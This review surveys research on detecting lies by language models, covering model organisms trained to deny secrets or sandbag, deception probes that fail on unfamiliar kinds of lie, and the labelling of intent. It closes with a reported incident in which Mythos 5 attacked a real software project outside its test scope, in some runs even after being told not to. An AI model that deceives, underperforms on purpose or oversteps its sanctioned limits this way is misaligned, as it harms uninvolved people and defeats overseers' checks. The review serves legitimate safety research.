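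Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. The developers of three families had checked only the models' behaviour. One of these families was trained to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and its developers wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". The developers of three other families had kept the secret or its trigger out of the training text, but the models could still have learned statistical patterns around it.

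The best evidence was for Gender Secret, a family of models trained to assume that every user is a woman (or, in other versions, a man) and to deny knowing the user's gender. A model that really believes this should apply the belief in unfamiliar situations, but on new questions, the original version trained to assume users are women still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

Many of these organisms start from Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself. When asked about four bad habits, such as inventing citations, it confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time before any special training. Two Qwen models confessed at most 2.5% of the time. A researcher who relies on confessions to establish what Llama believes will therefore get many wrong labels.

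Sometimes even the factual part of a label is doubtful. Cooney and colleagues had a model review one set of examples in which pressure about harmful uses was supposed to make Llama give wrong answers. In 34% of the examples marked as lies, the reviewing model disagreed with the official correct answer. The reviewing model will have made mistakes too, but some of the answers marked as lies may have been correct.

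### Thirteen organisms with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues built their own organisms by training seven hidden behaviours into each of two Qwen models that write out their reasoning. The behaviours include new versions of Gender Secret and deliberately getting maths questions wrong when they are in English. They excluded one of the 14 combinations because it did not lie consistently, which left 13 organisms.

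To make a model organism, they wrote a system prompt that describes the behaviour and how to deny it, then collected the base model's responses to about 2,000 questions with this prompt in place. Another model tidied up the responses, and they trained the base model on them without the system prompt. The resulting organism behaves as if the prompt were still there.

When a user asks one Gender Secret organism to translate a story about going to the bakery into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes "je suis allée", the feminine form. When the user asks directly about their gender, it reasons that it knows the user is female but should deny it, and replies that it has no information.

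The researchers checked for belief mainly by discarding any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of it. However, the training text included reasoning, so an organism might have learned to write "the user is female" out of habit too. The researchers therefore wrote new questions where the belief would matter but wasn't mentioned. The Gender Secret organisms acted on the expected gender in 60% of cases for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of disguised maths problems. Perfect scores were unlikely, since an organism can often answer such questions acceptably without using the belief.

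These results are good evidence for the six organisms in those two families. The other seven organisms had no such test, so their labels depend much more on the written reasoning.

### How the detectors performed

For comparison, Cooney and colleagues also created Varied Deception, a set of about 5,000 answers to trivia questions. Half of the answers were given under one of 64 system prompts that encourage honesty, and half under one of 64 that encourage lying, through pressure, role-play or direct orders. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They concede that some role-play prompts may have changed the model's belief, so they regard the set mainly as a way to compare detectors.

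They tested four detectors:

- **The Apollo probe**, an earlier design, reads the model's activations during its answer.
- **The Did-You-Lie probe**, their own, asks the model whether it just lied and reads the activation at its yes or no.
- **The unrelated-questions classifier** asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie and looks at the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no".
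- **The chain-of-thought judge** is GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's reasoning and answer and rates its confidence that the model lied.

Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag. A detector that flags nothing scores 0.5, the average of 0% and 100%, which is the same as guessing. The table gives medians.

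| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The chain-of-thought judge scored 0.82 on trained lies. On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters). This is encouraging, but the table shows that a good score on prompted lies guarantees little about the score on trained ones.

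Part of the fall in balanced accuracy comes from the thresholds, which the researchers set so that each of these three detectors would flag 1% of a set of ordinary responses. The Apollo probe has an AUROC of 0.75, as high as the Did-You-Lie probe's, so it still tends to score trained lies above honest answers. But most of the lies must fall below its threshold. An operator with some labelled examples from the organism could choose a better threshold, but someone looking for an unknown lie wouldn't have such examples.

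Training doesn't always explain the failures either. When the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the Gender Secret instructions as a prompt, the Apollo probe scored 0.50 and the unrelated-questions classifier 0.51, so these two fail on this type of lie even when the model hasn't been trained to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training the behaviour into the model weakened this probe's performance.

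Wrong labels could also have lowered the scores. Suppose a detector has a balanced accuracy of A when all the labels are right. If a share m of the "lies" are really sincere statements, and the detector treats them like other honest answers, its measured score will be

½ + (1 − m)(A − ½)

If mislabelling alone caused the Did-You-Lie probe's fall from 0.81 to 0.65, the mislabelled share m would have to be about 52%. For the Apollo probe, it would have to be about 94%. Scattered labelling mistakes are very unlikely to be that common after the researchers' filtering. But if an organism's reasoning is only a trained habit, all of its "lies" are mislabelled. The tests on new questions make this unlikely for the six organisms tested, but it remains possible for the rest.

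### Why the judge had an advantage

The researchers kept a lie only if the organism's reasoning revealed its belief, and the judge then read the same reasoning. Suppose an organism tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals its belief in 60 of them. A judge might catch 54 of those 60 but only 4 of the other 40. With the 40 filtered out, the judge appears to catch 90% of lies, when it catches only 58%.

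On prompted lies, which had no such filter, the judge scored 0.95 and 0.97 on the two Qwen models but 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering. This gap shows how much the judge depends on written reasoning. Cooney and colleagues say that their checks favoured the judge.

They also explain why this kind of bias is hard to avoid. To label a statement as a lie, researchers have to show that the model believes the opposite, and any method that can show this is already a lie detector. A test can therefore label as lies only those that some existing method can catch. If a model hid its belief from every method, its lies would be labelled "honest" or left out of the test.

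The circularity is less of a problem when the labels come from a source that the detector doesn't use. The Apollo probe reads only the answer, so labels based on the reasoning don't give it the direct advantage that the judge has. Its failure is informative because lies that a model spells out in its reasoning are probably among the easier ones to detect. A success would have been less informative, since the probe might still miss lies that leave no written trace. The inference from the probe's failure assumes that lies that are easy for one method to detect tend to be easy for others, which Cooney and colleagues list as an open question.

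*Telling FIBS* (2026) used the same filter when it tested probes on eight model organisms trained to deny a hidden goal. A language model that knew the goal labelled each response, and the researchers then kept only the lies flagged by the same type of chain-of-thought monitor as Cooney and colleagues'. This makes the labels more reliable but excludes the lies that a text-reading monitor would miss.

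### How far the attempt succeeds

Cooney and colleagues find it plausible that a lie detector can be a useful tool among several in an investigation, even if it responds to something that merely accompanies lying. They consider a stronger hope far out of reach, namely that a detector can support a claim such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has a certain goal".

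That seems right, and the study's labels improve on earlier ones. Tests on unfamiliar tasks now provide evidence that the Gender Secret and maths organisms use the information they deny having. But all 13 organisms come from two closely related models, and none was trained to evade the detectors. Their training also started from prompted behaviour, so they may resemble prompted liars more than a model that learned to lie by itself would.

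The organisms also don't provide examples of strategic deception. The prompt behind Gender Secret told the model that its "policy" was to deny knowing the user's gender. An organism that follows this policy says something it believes is false, which meets Cooney and colleagues' definition of a lie, but it doesn't obviously aim to mislead the user or benefit from doing so. The poker player's bluff depends on what the opponent will think, and the study didn't test whether the organisms' denials similarly depend on what the user will think. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found similar problems in the wider research on strategic deception. Most studies it reviewed relied on explicit prompting or strong guidance, and none adequately separated strategic reasoning from patterns the model had learned in training.

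## Do deception probes recognise kinds of lying they were not trained on?

Deception probes usually don't recognise new kinds of lying well enough to be relied on. A probe trained on one kind of lie can distinguish new examples of that kind from honest answers almost perfectly, often with an AUROC above 0.95. On other kinds, its AUROC typically averages between 0.55 and 0.75, and it sometimes rates honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Researchers disagree about whether this drop is due to deception itself, the labels or the training data.

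### One fact, two instructions

Most of this research builds on the Apollo probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. They trained it on pairs of instructions, each followed by the same simple fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", presented as if the model had written it. One instruction tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a dishonest person. The probe is a logistic regression trained to predict from the model's activations which instruction the model received.

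The statement is the same in both versions, so a probe can't tell them apart by its wording. The researchers also leave out the last five tokens, so the activations come from a fragment like "The blue whale is the", before the sentence is true or false. They hoped the main difference left for the probe to learn would be the model's intention to deceive.

Early results were very good. The probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests where models concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations, according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). These situations have little in common with the probe's training examples, such as facts about whales.

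Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues later could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the harmless responses, so longer responses counted for more. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold on whole responses, the share of lies caught on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The AUROCs are unaffected because they don't depend on a threshold.

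The probe also flagged harmless fiction and role-play. It may partly be detecting the difference between recalling facts and making things up.

### Two thousand probes

Natarajan and colleagues studied what makes an instruction-pair probe work. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the facts, the layer and the tokens used, and measured how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. The instruction pair explained 70.6%, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

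They next wrote pairs for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment, forgery and white lies. The pair for concealment, for instance, contrasts being transparent about the basis for a claim with hiding it. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The default pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe, which they chose using a small set of separate examples, had 0.721. When they picked the best of the targeted probes for each dataset, the mean rose to 0.797. The gain varied a great deal:

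| Dataset | Default pair | Best targeted pair |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game (told to persuade the user of something false) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The figure of 0.797 is an upper bound on what choosing among these probes could achieve. Natarajan and colleagues ran every targeted probe on each dataset's labelled test examples and reported the best one. An operator monitoring live traffic has no such labels and doesn't know what kind of lie to expect.

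Picking the probe with the highest measured AUROC also favours probes that scored well by chance. Suppose 16 probes all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the 16 measurements will be about 0.75 on average. Errors could easily be this large on some of the datasets, one of which has only 54 examples.

But the advantage isn't all luck. When the researchers picked the best probe using half of a dataset, it came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They then prompted the model to produce each of the 16 types of deception and tested the probes on its responses. The matching probe beat the default in 12 cases and ranked in the top three in eight, compared with about three expected by chance. Knowing the type of deception in advance therefore helps, but not reliably.

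Natarajan and colleagues recommend that companies decide which kinds of deception worry them and train a probe for each. This is sensible for a sales assistant that might exaggerate what a product can do, but less helpful for a model that might conceal something in a way nobody has thought of.

The 70.6% figure shows that the instruction matters more than the subject of the facts. The researchers also infer from it that these probes detect deceptive intent rather than the content of a statement, but this doesn't follow, because changing an instruction can affect much more than intent, including which character the model is playing.

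In one of the researchers' examples, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson was asked whether the company had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, and it answered truthfully. The default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while the probe trained on overt lies correctly treated it as honest. The researchers suggest that the default probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

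Their best probes depended on matching the pair to the dataset. Cooney and colleagues instead trained a single Apollo-style probe for each model on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied pairs. The more varied instructions didn't produce a better general detector. Across 31 models, median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81, although DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 0.85 to 0.91 while Qwen 3.5 27B dropped from 0.95 to 0.82.

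However, when Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the remaining 20%, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain information that separates the examples labelled deceptive from those labelled honest, but this information may differ between datasets and may not represent deception.

### Lies with different motives and subjects

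Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues published Liars' Bench in November 2025 to test detectors on a wider range of lies. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets. Four open models wrote them, so the lies are on-policy, unlike the prepared statements in an instruction pair. The datasets differ along two dimensions: the model's reason for lying, and what the belief it contradicts is about. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, describe four of them:

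| Dataset | What the lie is about | What prompts it |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | The model itself, such as whether it is a human or an AI | An instruction to convince the user |
| Gender Secret | The user's gender, which training taught the model to assume | Training to keep it secret |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | A fact about biology or computer security | A user with a harmful purpose |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | Whether the model knows the answer to a hazardous question | The hazard |

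With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary answers, instruction-pair probes had a balanced accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing on most of the datasets. A language model that read the transcripts did best overall, but it couldn't detect the lies in the Knowledge Report, because the transcripts don't show what the tested model knows. Only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected those lies.

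The instruction-pair probe for Llama 3.3 70B did worse than guessing on the Knowledge Report. Its AUROC was 0.12, meaning that it rated the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie in 88% of pairs. Moustafa and colleagues found similar results on Mistral Small, where five kinds of probe had AUROCs from 0.12 to 0.19. They conclude that a model represents a plain fabrication and a false denial of knowledge in opposite ways.

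There may be a simpler explanation. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, counted the replies in the Llama version of the dataset. Of 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of 2,000 honest answers. A classifier that ignores the activations and calls every denial a lie therefore has an AUROC of

½ + ½ (125/139 − 135/2000) = 0.916

A classifier that labels every denial as honest gets 0.084, so a probe could get about 0.12 just by giving low deception scores to replies like "I do not know the answer", whether or not they were true.

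The result also depends on the layer. Al Zami and colleagues trained instruction-pair probes the same way at two layers of Llama. On the Knowledge Report, the AUROC was 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40, but even the layer 40 probe flagged none of the 139 lies at the 1% threshold.

To remove the effect of wording, they compared only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were false denials and 112 were honest. They first tried directions based on role-play, calculated by having the model play deceptive and honest characters and subtracting the average activations. The three main versions scored between 0.71 and 0.72, but the top 2.5% of random directions scored 0.733 or more. Random directions can score this high because the two groups of replies answer different questions, so their activations also differ by topic.

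A direction built from scripted denials did better. The researchers had Claude Opus write 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, such as ones about unrecorded details of real places. They added the same denial after every question and took the difference between the two groups' average activations. This direction separated false denials from identically worded honest ones with an AUROC of 0.793. It also worked on Mistral (0.840) and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test.

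This direction tracks whether a model can answer a question, which is much more clearly defined than deception. Researchers can check it beforehand, much as Yang and colleagues could look up a birth city. The direction is useful only for lies about what the model knows.

### Training a model to report its own lies

One explanation for these failures is that instruction-pair probes learn from text the model didn't write. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* by training detectors on a model's own lies. They devised 12 settings that encourage lying and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. In one setting, a chess-playing model is told that it will be shut down and deleted if its rating goes above 1,200. It picks the weaker of two moves and, when asked, says that was the best it could do.

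The researchers used Gemma 3 models as detectors instead of activation probes. They trained the models, by adjusting a small set of added weights, to answer "Did you lie?" about their own transcripts with a single letter. They trained on half of the types of lie and tested on both halves. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data. On the other types it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without any training, so using on-policy lies did not solve the problem of generalising to new types of lie.

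Transfer seemed to depend on how similar the tasks looked. A detector trained on models falsely denying that they could draw pictures with text characters also worked on the chess setting, where models also pretended to lack an ability. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play, and detectors trained on other kinds of lying were nearly useless for sandbagging.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that a model may not have access to the reason for its own answer. In one setting, the example questions have a star beside the correct option, so the model learns to follow the star. It is then asked how to record the size, number and weight of fish in several lakes. The right answer is "a chart", but the star is beside "a graph". The model picks the graph and explains that a graph is best for comparing quantities, without mentioning the star. This response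 is labelled as a lie about the model's reasoning. But if the part of the computation that writes the explanation has no information about the star's influence, the model is making up a plausible reason rather than hiding the real one. In that case, training on the label could not teach the model to report the star's influence.

Another explanation is that some of the labelled lies are reflexes, like the stick insect's disguise in Smith and colleagues' comparison. This is a particular concern for sycophancy, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. The researchers originally counted an answer as sycophantic if it changed to match the user's opinion, but models also change their answers at random. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with and without the user's opinion, and its answer switches towards that opinion 60 times and away from it 50 times. Only about ten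 of the 60 switches are likely to be due to the opinion, but the original rule would label all 60 as lies.

GPT-5 changed about 25% of the labels when it reviewed them with all the available information. It changed 46% of the labels for self-sycophancy, in which a model favours its own earlier statements. GPT-5's judgement is also imperfect. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all ten sycophancy examples they compared, but on only seven of ten examples about whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning.

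The last explanation, which Smith and colleagues also raised, is that role-play and other prompts may change what the model believes. If so, a detector that learns to predict the label has learned to recognise a change of context.

Under all three explanations, a detector could score well in familiar settings by learning their surface features, such as agreement with the user or claims of inability. Hopkins and colleagues did not test which explanation is right.

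### Detectors that learned something else

Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. The classifier relies on a cue that predicts the labels in its training data but isn't the category people care about. Klein illustrated this problem with restaurant reviews. It is easiest to see when researchers remove the cue.

In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues studied a detector meant to tell sandbagging from honest effort by reading the text a model produces. It caught 89% of the deceptive cases when the test mixed text from different models, but 2% when the deceptive and honest texts came from the same model. The detector had learned to recognise which model was writing, and could even tell apart two sets of honest answers from different models.

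This mistake is easy to make when the deceptive answers come from one model and the honest ones from another, because any habit of phrasing that distinguishes the models also predicts the label. Splitting the data at random into training and test sets doesn't help, because the same habits appear in both. Lin and colleagues recommend testing on pairs from the same model and checking that a detector doesn't separate one set of honest text from another. They also compared a model's answers across contexts, which caught 67% of cases at a false-positive rate of 5%. So there was some evidence of sandbagging that the original detector wasn't using.

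Perfect transfer can also be misleading. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) trained linear probes on a small Qwen model's lies about geography, science or history, and tested each probe on lies about the other two subjects. Every probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on both. This looks like strong evidence that the model represents lies about different subjects in the same way.

But every lie came from a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. A probe that recognised only the fiction game would also score 1.0 on all three subjects. Nyoma points this out and suggests training on one format and testing on another. The AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, which is consistent with the probes using an easily detected feature of the prompt.

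In a separate test, Nyoma changed both the format and the model family, and the mean AUROC was 0.821. This makes it less likely that the template alone explains the probe's performance. But the main experiment used only 12 facts per subject and changed only the topic of the lie. A developer would also need to know whether the probe works when the motive or form of the lie changes.

### Restricting what a probe can use

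If a probe fails because it relies on shortcuts, removing them from its input might help. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B. The probes were trained on role-playing lies and tested on three other datasets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging.

The researchers first used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. They kept the top 100 directions, which reduced each response from thousands of numbers to 100. A probe trained on these numbers with the test dataset's own labels could still do well, reaching an AUROC of 0.869 on sandbagging. A probe trained on role-playing lies with the full activations reached only 0.606. The 100 numbers therefore contained enough information to detect sandbagging, but training on role-playing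 lies produced a probe direction that didn't work for it.

Yoo and Skapars then looked for a smaller set of components that would transfer. They added components one at a time, choosing whichever most improved performance on the test dataset, but still fitted the probe's weights to role-playing lies. With about 14 components, the AUROC on sandbagging rose to 0.832. On reports about insider trading, it rose from 0.706 to 0.929 with about 15. Like Natarajan and colleagues' 0.797, these scores are upper bounds, because choosing the components required labels from the test dataset.

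The components that the original probe weighted most heavily were not the ones that transferred. To find better ones without test labels, the researchers showed a language model the role-playing responses with the highest and lowest values on each component. The language model described the contrast and rated how likely that contrast was to apply elsewhere. The researchers used the 19 components that received the top rating in both runs as the probe's input.

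| Test dataset | All activations | Components chosen from descriptions | Components chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The descriptions closed 78% of the gap on insider trading, since (0.881 − 0.706) / (0.929 − 0.706) = 0.78, but only 25% on sandbagging, the dataset least like the training data. The third dataset wasn't informative because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874 on it. These results are promising, but they come from one model and one training dataset.

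A related approach builds the components from characters that the model plays. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that probes limited to the leading components transferred better than probes on the full activations. That result doesn't seem to hold generally. When Al Zami and colleagues tried the approach on Llama 3.3 70B, the limited probes averaged 0.639 on other kinds of lie, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes.

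### Many kinds of deception, bad labels or narrow training?

The most direct evidence that the training data are too narrow comes from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to tell true from false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one type worked on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on two further kinds of lie. One was sycophancy. In the other, the user asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the user's expectations and counted as the lie.

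The researchers then trained one probe on all of the datasets together, and it did well on every kind of lie. A single direction could therefore separate lies from honest statements in every dataset, though training on one kind of lie didn't find it. The researchers conclude that models have some truth directions that work for many kinds of statement and others that work for only one.

To explain which probes transfer, they compared the weights a and b of two probes using

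similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. This is the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. It accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between their weights. The close fit is not very surprising. If b is the weights of a probe trained on the test dataset, and that probe is nearly perfect, then another probe whose scores closely track its scores will also do well. The formula is no use for predicting performance on an unknown kind of lie, because computing it requires a probe already trained on that kind.

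The joint probe has a similar limitation, because its test examples were new but came from kinds of lie in its training data. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may still escape a broadly trained detector. A harder test is to train a probe on several kinds of lie and test it on one that was left out. Al Zami and colleagues did this with six datasets on Llama. Probes trained on a single dataset averaged 0.732 on the other five, whereas probes trained on five averaged 0.850 on the sixth. The gain from broader data is substantial, although some of the datasets overlap, such as Harm-Pressure Choice and the Knowledge Report, which draw on the same collection of hazardous questions.

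Other attempts to broaden the data didn't help. Hopkins and colleagues found that combining datasets did not improve performance on unfamiliar types of lie. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes with added examples of fabrication, omission or exaggeration, or a mixture of the three, and the mixture never worked best. Their experiment is weaker evidence because it added only 1,000 examples and did not test for statistical significance. Training on more kinds of lie seems to help in some setups, but there is no sign yet that training on enough of them lets a probe handle any new kind.

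Bad labels are part of the problem. Cooney and colleagues found that their reviewing model disagreed with 34% of the lie labels and 13% of the honest labels in the Llama examples from Harm-Pressure Choice. They suspect that roughly a third of the underlying questions have wrong or ambiguous answers.

But random labelling mistakes can't explain why detectors do so much worse on unfamiliar lies. Hopkins and colleagues' detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar types. By Menon and colleagues' formula, even a perfect detector could score that high only if the two error rates, α and β, added up to 0.10 or less. If the unfamiliar types had the same error rates, a measured AUROC of 0.725 would correspond to a true one of at most (0.725 − 0.05) / 0.9 = 0.75.

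Systematic labelling mistakes are more damaging. If every switch towards the user's opinion is labelled a lie, a detector can learn to spot agreement and score very well on sycophancy. It will then fail on sandbagging, which involves no agreement. The labels for sycophancy and role-play are the most open to this criticism. Labels for plain false denials of knowledge are less open to it, because researchers have checked that the model knows the answer, but probes often fail on those denials too.

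The results fit well with the explanation that different kinds of lie share some features inside a model, but a probe trained on one kind mostly learns the features specific to that kind. If the kinds had nothing in common, the joint probe and the gain from training on five datasets would be hard to explain. More varied training can correct a probe's reliance on these specific features for kinds of lie that researchers already have examples of.

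None of these methods is yet close to what an operator would need. Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds for six detectors separately on each dataset, so that each detector would flag 1% of that dataset's honest answers. An operator facing an unfamiliar kind of lie would have less information for setting thresholds, but even with this advantage, no detector caught more than 47% of the lies on any of the four models.

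## Can intent and power-seeking be labelled?

Labellers agree moderately well on what a user appears to want, because the evidence is in the request. A model's intent is harder to label, because whether the model meant to bring something about depends on what it would have done in a slightly different situation. A labeller therefore needs experimental results as well as a transcript. Power-seeking has several workable definitions, but whether a request for file access counts as power-seeking depends on which one the labeller uses.

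### What the user seems to want

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, built a dataset called AIMS to test whether safety classifiers improve when they learn from written descriptions of users' intent. They started with WildGuardMix, an existing collection of prompts labelled safe or harmful. They used three classifiers trained on part of it to score the rest, and kept prompts with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% of these borderline prompts are labelled adversarial in WildGuardMix, which often means a cover story disguises the request.

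Six university students annotated prompts by writing one sentence about what the user wanted and rating the prompt on a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". The researchers later reduced the ratings to two labels. The finished dataset has 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

On the 225 prompts with more than one annotator, kappa for the two labels was 0.55. If the disagreements were random mistakes and the classes were balanced, a perfect classifier would match a given annotator about 87% of the time. Kappa doesn't apply to the written intents, which were instead converted to vectors and compared by direction, with 1 meaning identical. Pairs of sentences by two people scored 0.62 on average, while pairs by a person and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50. By this measure, people's descriptions resemble each other more than they resemble the model's, but 0.62 can't be read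 as a rate of agreement.

The AIMS guidelines required the students to use only the prompt and not to guess at the user's true motivation beyond what the text supports. This makes the category easier to define, but the label then records the apparent purpose of a request instead of the user's actual intent. For example, an administrator and an attacker could both ask a coding agent, in the same words, to scan the same 200 addresses. Both requests should get the same description, although only the attacker intends to break in, and no classifier that sees only the prompt could tell the two users apart.

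Even a prompt's apparent purpose doesn't determine its harm label. One prompt asks for a comedy sketch that seems to be about refugees but uses misdirection. The annotator described the intent as getting "a script for a comedy sketch about refugees" and rated the prompt "uncertain harmful". Nothing in that description is harmful, so the rating must depend on something the description left out.

To check whether the students' labels were better than the originals, Ferrao and colleagues trained the same classifier on the same prompts with each set of labels. They measured F1, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are right) with recall R (the share of harmful prompts caught):

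F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The students' labels raised the mean F1 on held-out data from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding the written intents raised it to 0.822. If precision stayed at 0.80, the first rise would mean catching about 82 of every 100 harmful prompts instead of 80.

That is a small gain, given that the students disagreed with the original label on 27.5% of the prompts. The relabelling may matter mainly for borderline prompts, which are only some of the test examples. The test labels also follow different rules, so better training labels won't necessarily match them. The gain could also be partly luck. When the researchers retrained a different classifier on ten samples of training pairs, its F1 had a standard deviation of 0.010. The comparison is weak evidence that the students' labels are better, and it doesn't test whether the students identified anyone's real intention.

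A later experiment gives better evidence that the descriptions are useful. Rewarding a classifier for stating an intent that matched the human one, as well as for choosing the right label, raised its mean F1 from 0.818 to 0.836. A language model judged whether the intents matched, and on a sample of 100 it agreed with a human expert on 74% of the decisions.

### When does a model intend an outcome?

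Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of intention for AI systems in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted otherwise had the outcome been secured anyway. In a simplified form, suppose an agent chooses action a, which leads to outcome o. The agent intended o if there is some alternative action a′ for which

EU(a′, with o guaranteed) ≥ EU(a)

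EU is expected utility, the average value of the results as judged by the agent's own goals. If guaranteeing o makes another action at least as good as a, then getting o was part of the reason for choosing a.

Suppose keeping the customer is worth 10 to the customer-service model that writes "five days" when refunds take ten. The customer stays 90% of the time if they believe refunds take five days, and 60% if they believe ten. An audit flags the false reply, which reduces the model's payoff by 1. Writing "five days" is then worth 9 − 1 = 8, and writing "ten days" is worth 6.

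| Secured in advance | Value of "five days" | Value of "ten days" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 6 |
| The customer believes "five days" | 8 | 9 |
| The customer stays | 9 | 10 |
| The audit flags the reply | 8 | 5 |

If the customer were going to believe "five days" whatever the model wrote, the model would do better to write the truth and avoid the audit. So it intended the false belief, and by the same reasoning it intended to keep the customer. If the audit flag were guaranteed, the model would still have no reason to change its reply, so it didn't intend the flag, though it foresaw it.

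Suppose another model also writes "five days", but only because it misread the policy. It would write this whatever the customer believed or decided. The two transcripts can be identical, so a labeller can't tell from a transcript alone whether "intended to mislead" is right. A researcher could rerun the conversation after telling each model that the customer has already renewed for a year and can't cancel. The model in the table would switch to "ten days", while the one that misread the policy would still write "five days". Shkolnikov's test similarly checks whether a model prefers false reports only when it gains from them.

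A model that doesn't switch may still have intended the outcome. If the audit carried no penalty, both replies would be worth 9 once the false belief was secure, and the model might keep writing "five days" because switching would gain it nothing. The edited prompt could also change something else, such as whether the model treats the prompt as a test.

### The replay of the July incident

The UK AI Security Institute ran experiments of this kind after an incident in July 2026. It had asked Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had internet access, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

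Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. It may have attacked because it mistakenly believed this, or it might have attacked anyway, with the belief only an excuse. The institute couldn't tell which at first. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted the institute's researchers as unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

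In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access. On long tasks, a summary of the work so far periodically replaces the full record. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. In some runs Mythos 5 carried on with the task, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

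With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The attack therefore didn't depend on whether the evidence showed the maintainer to be real. The explicit ban stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 runs, so it wasn't simply ignoring the summary. The belief that the maintainer was simulated was probably not its reason for attacking.

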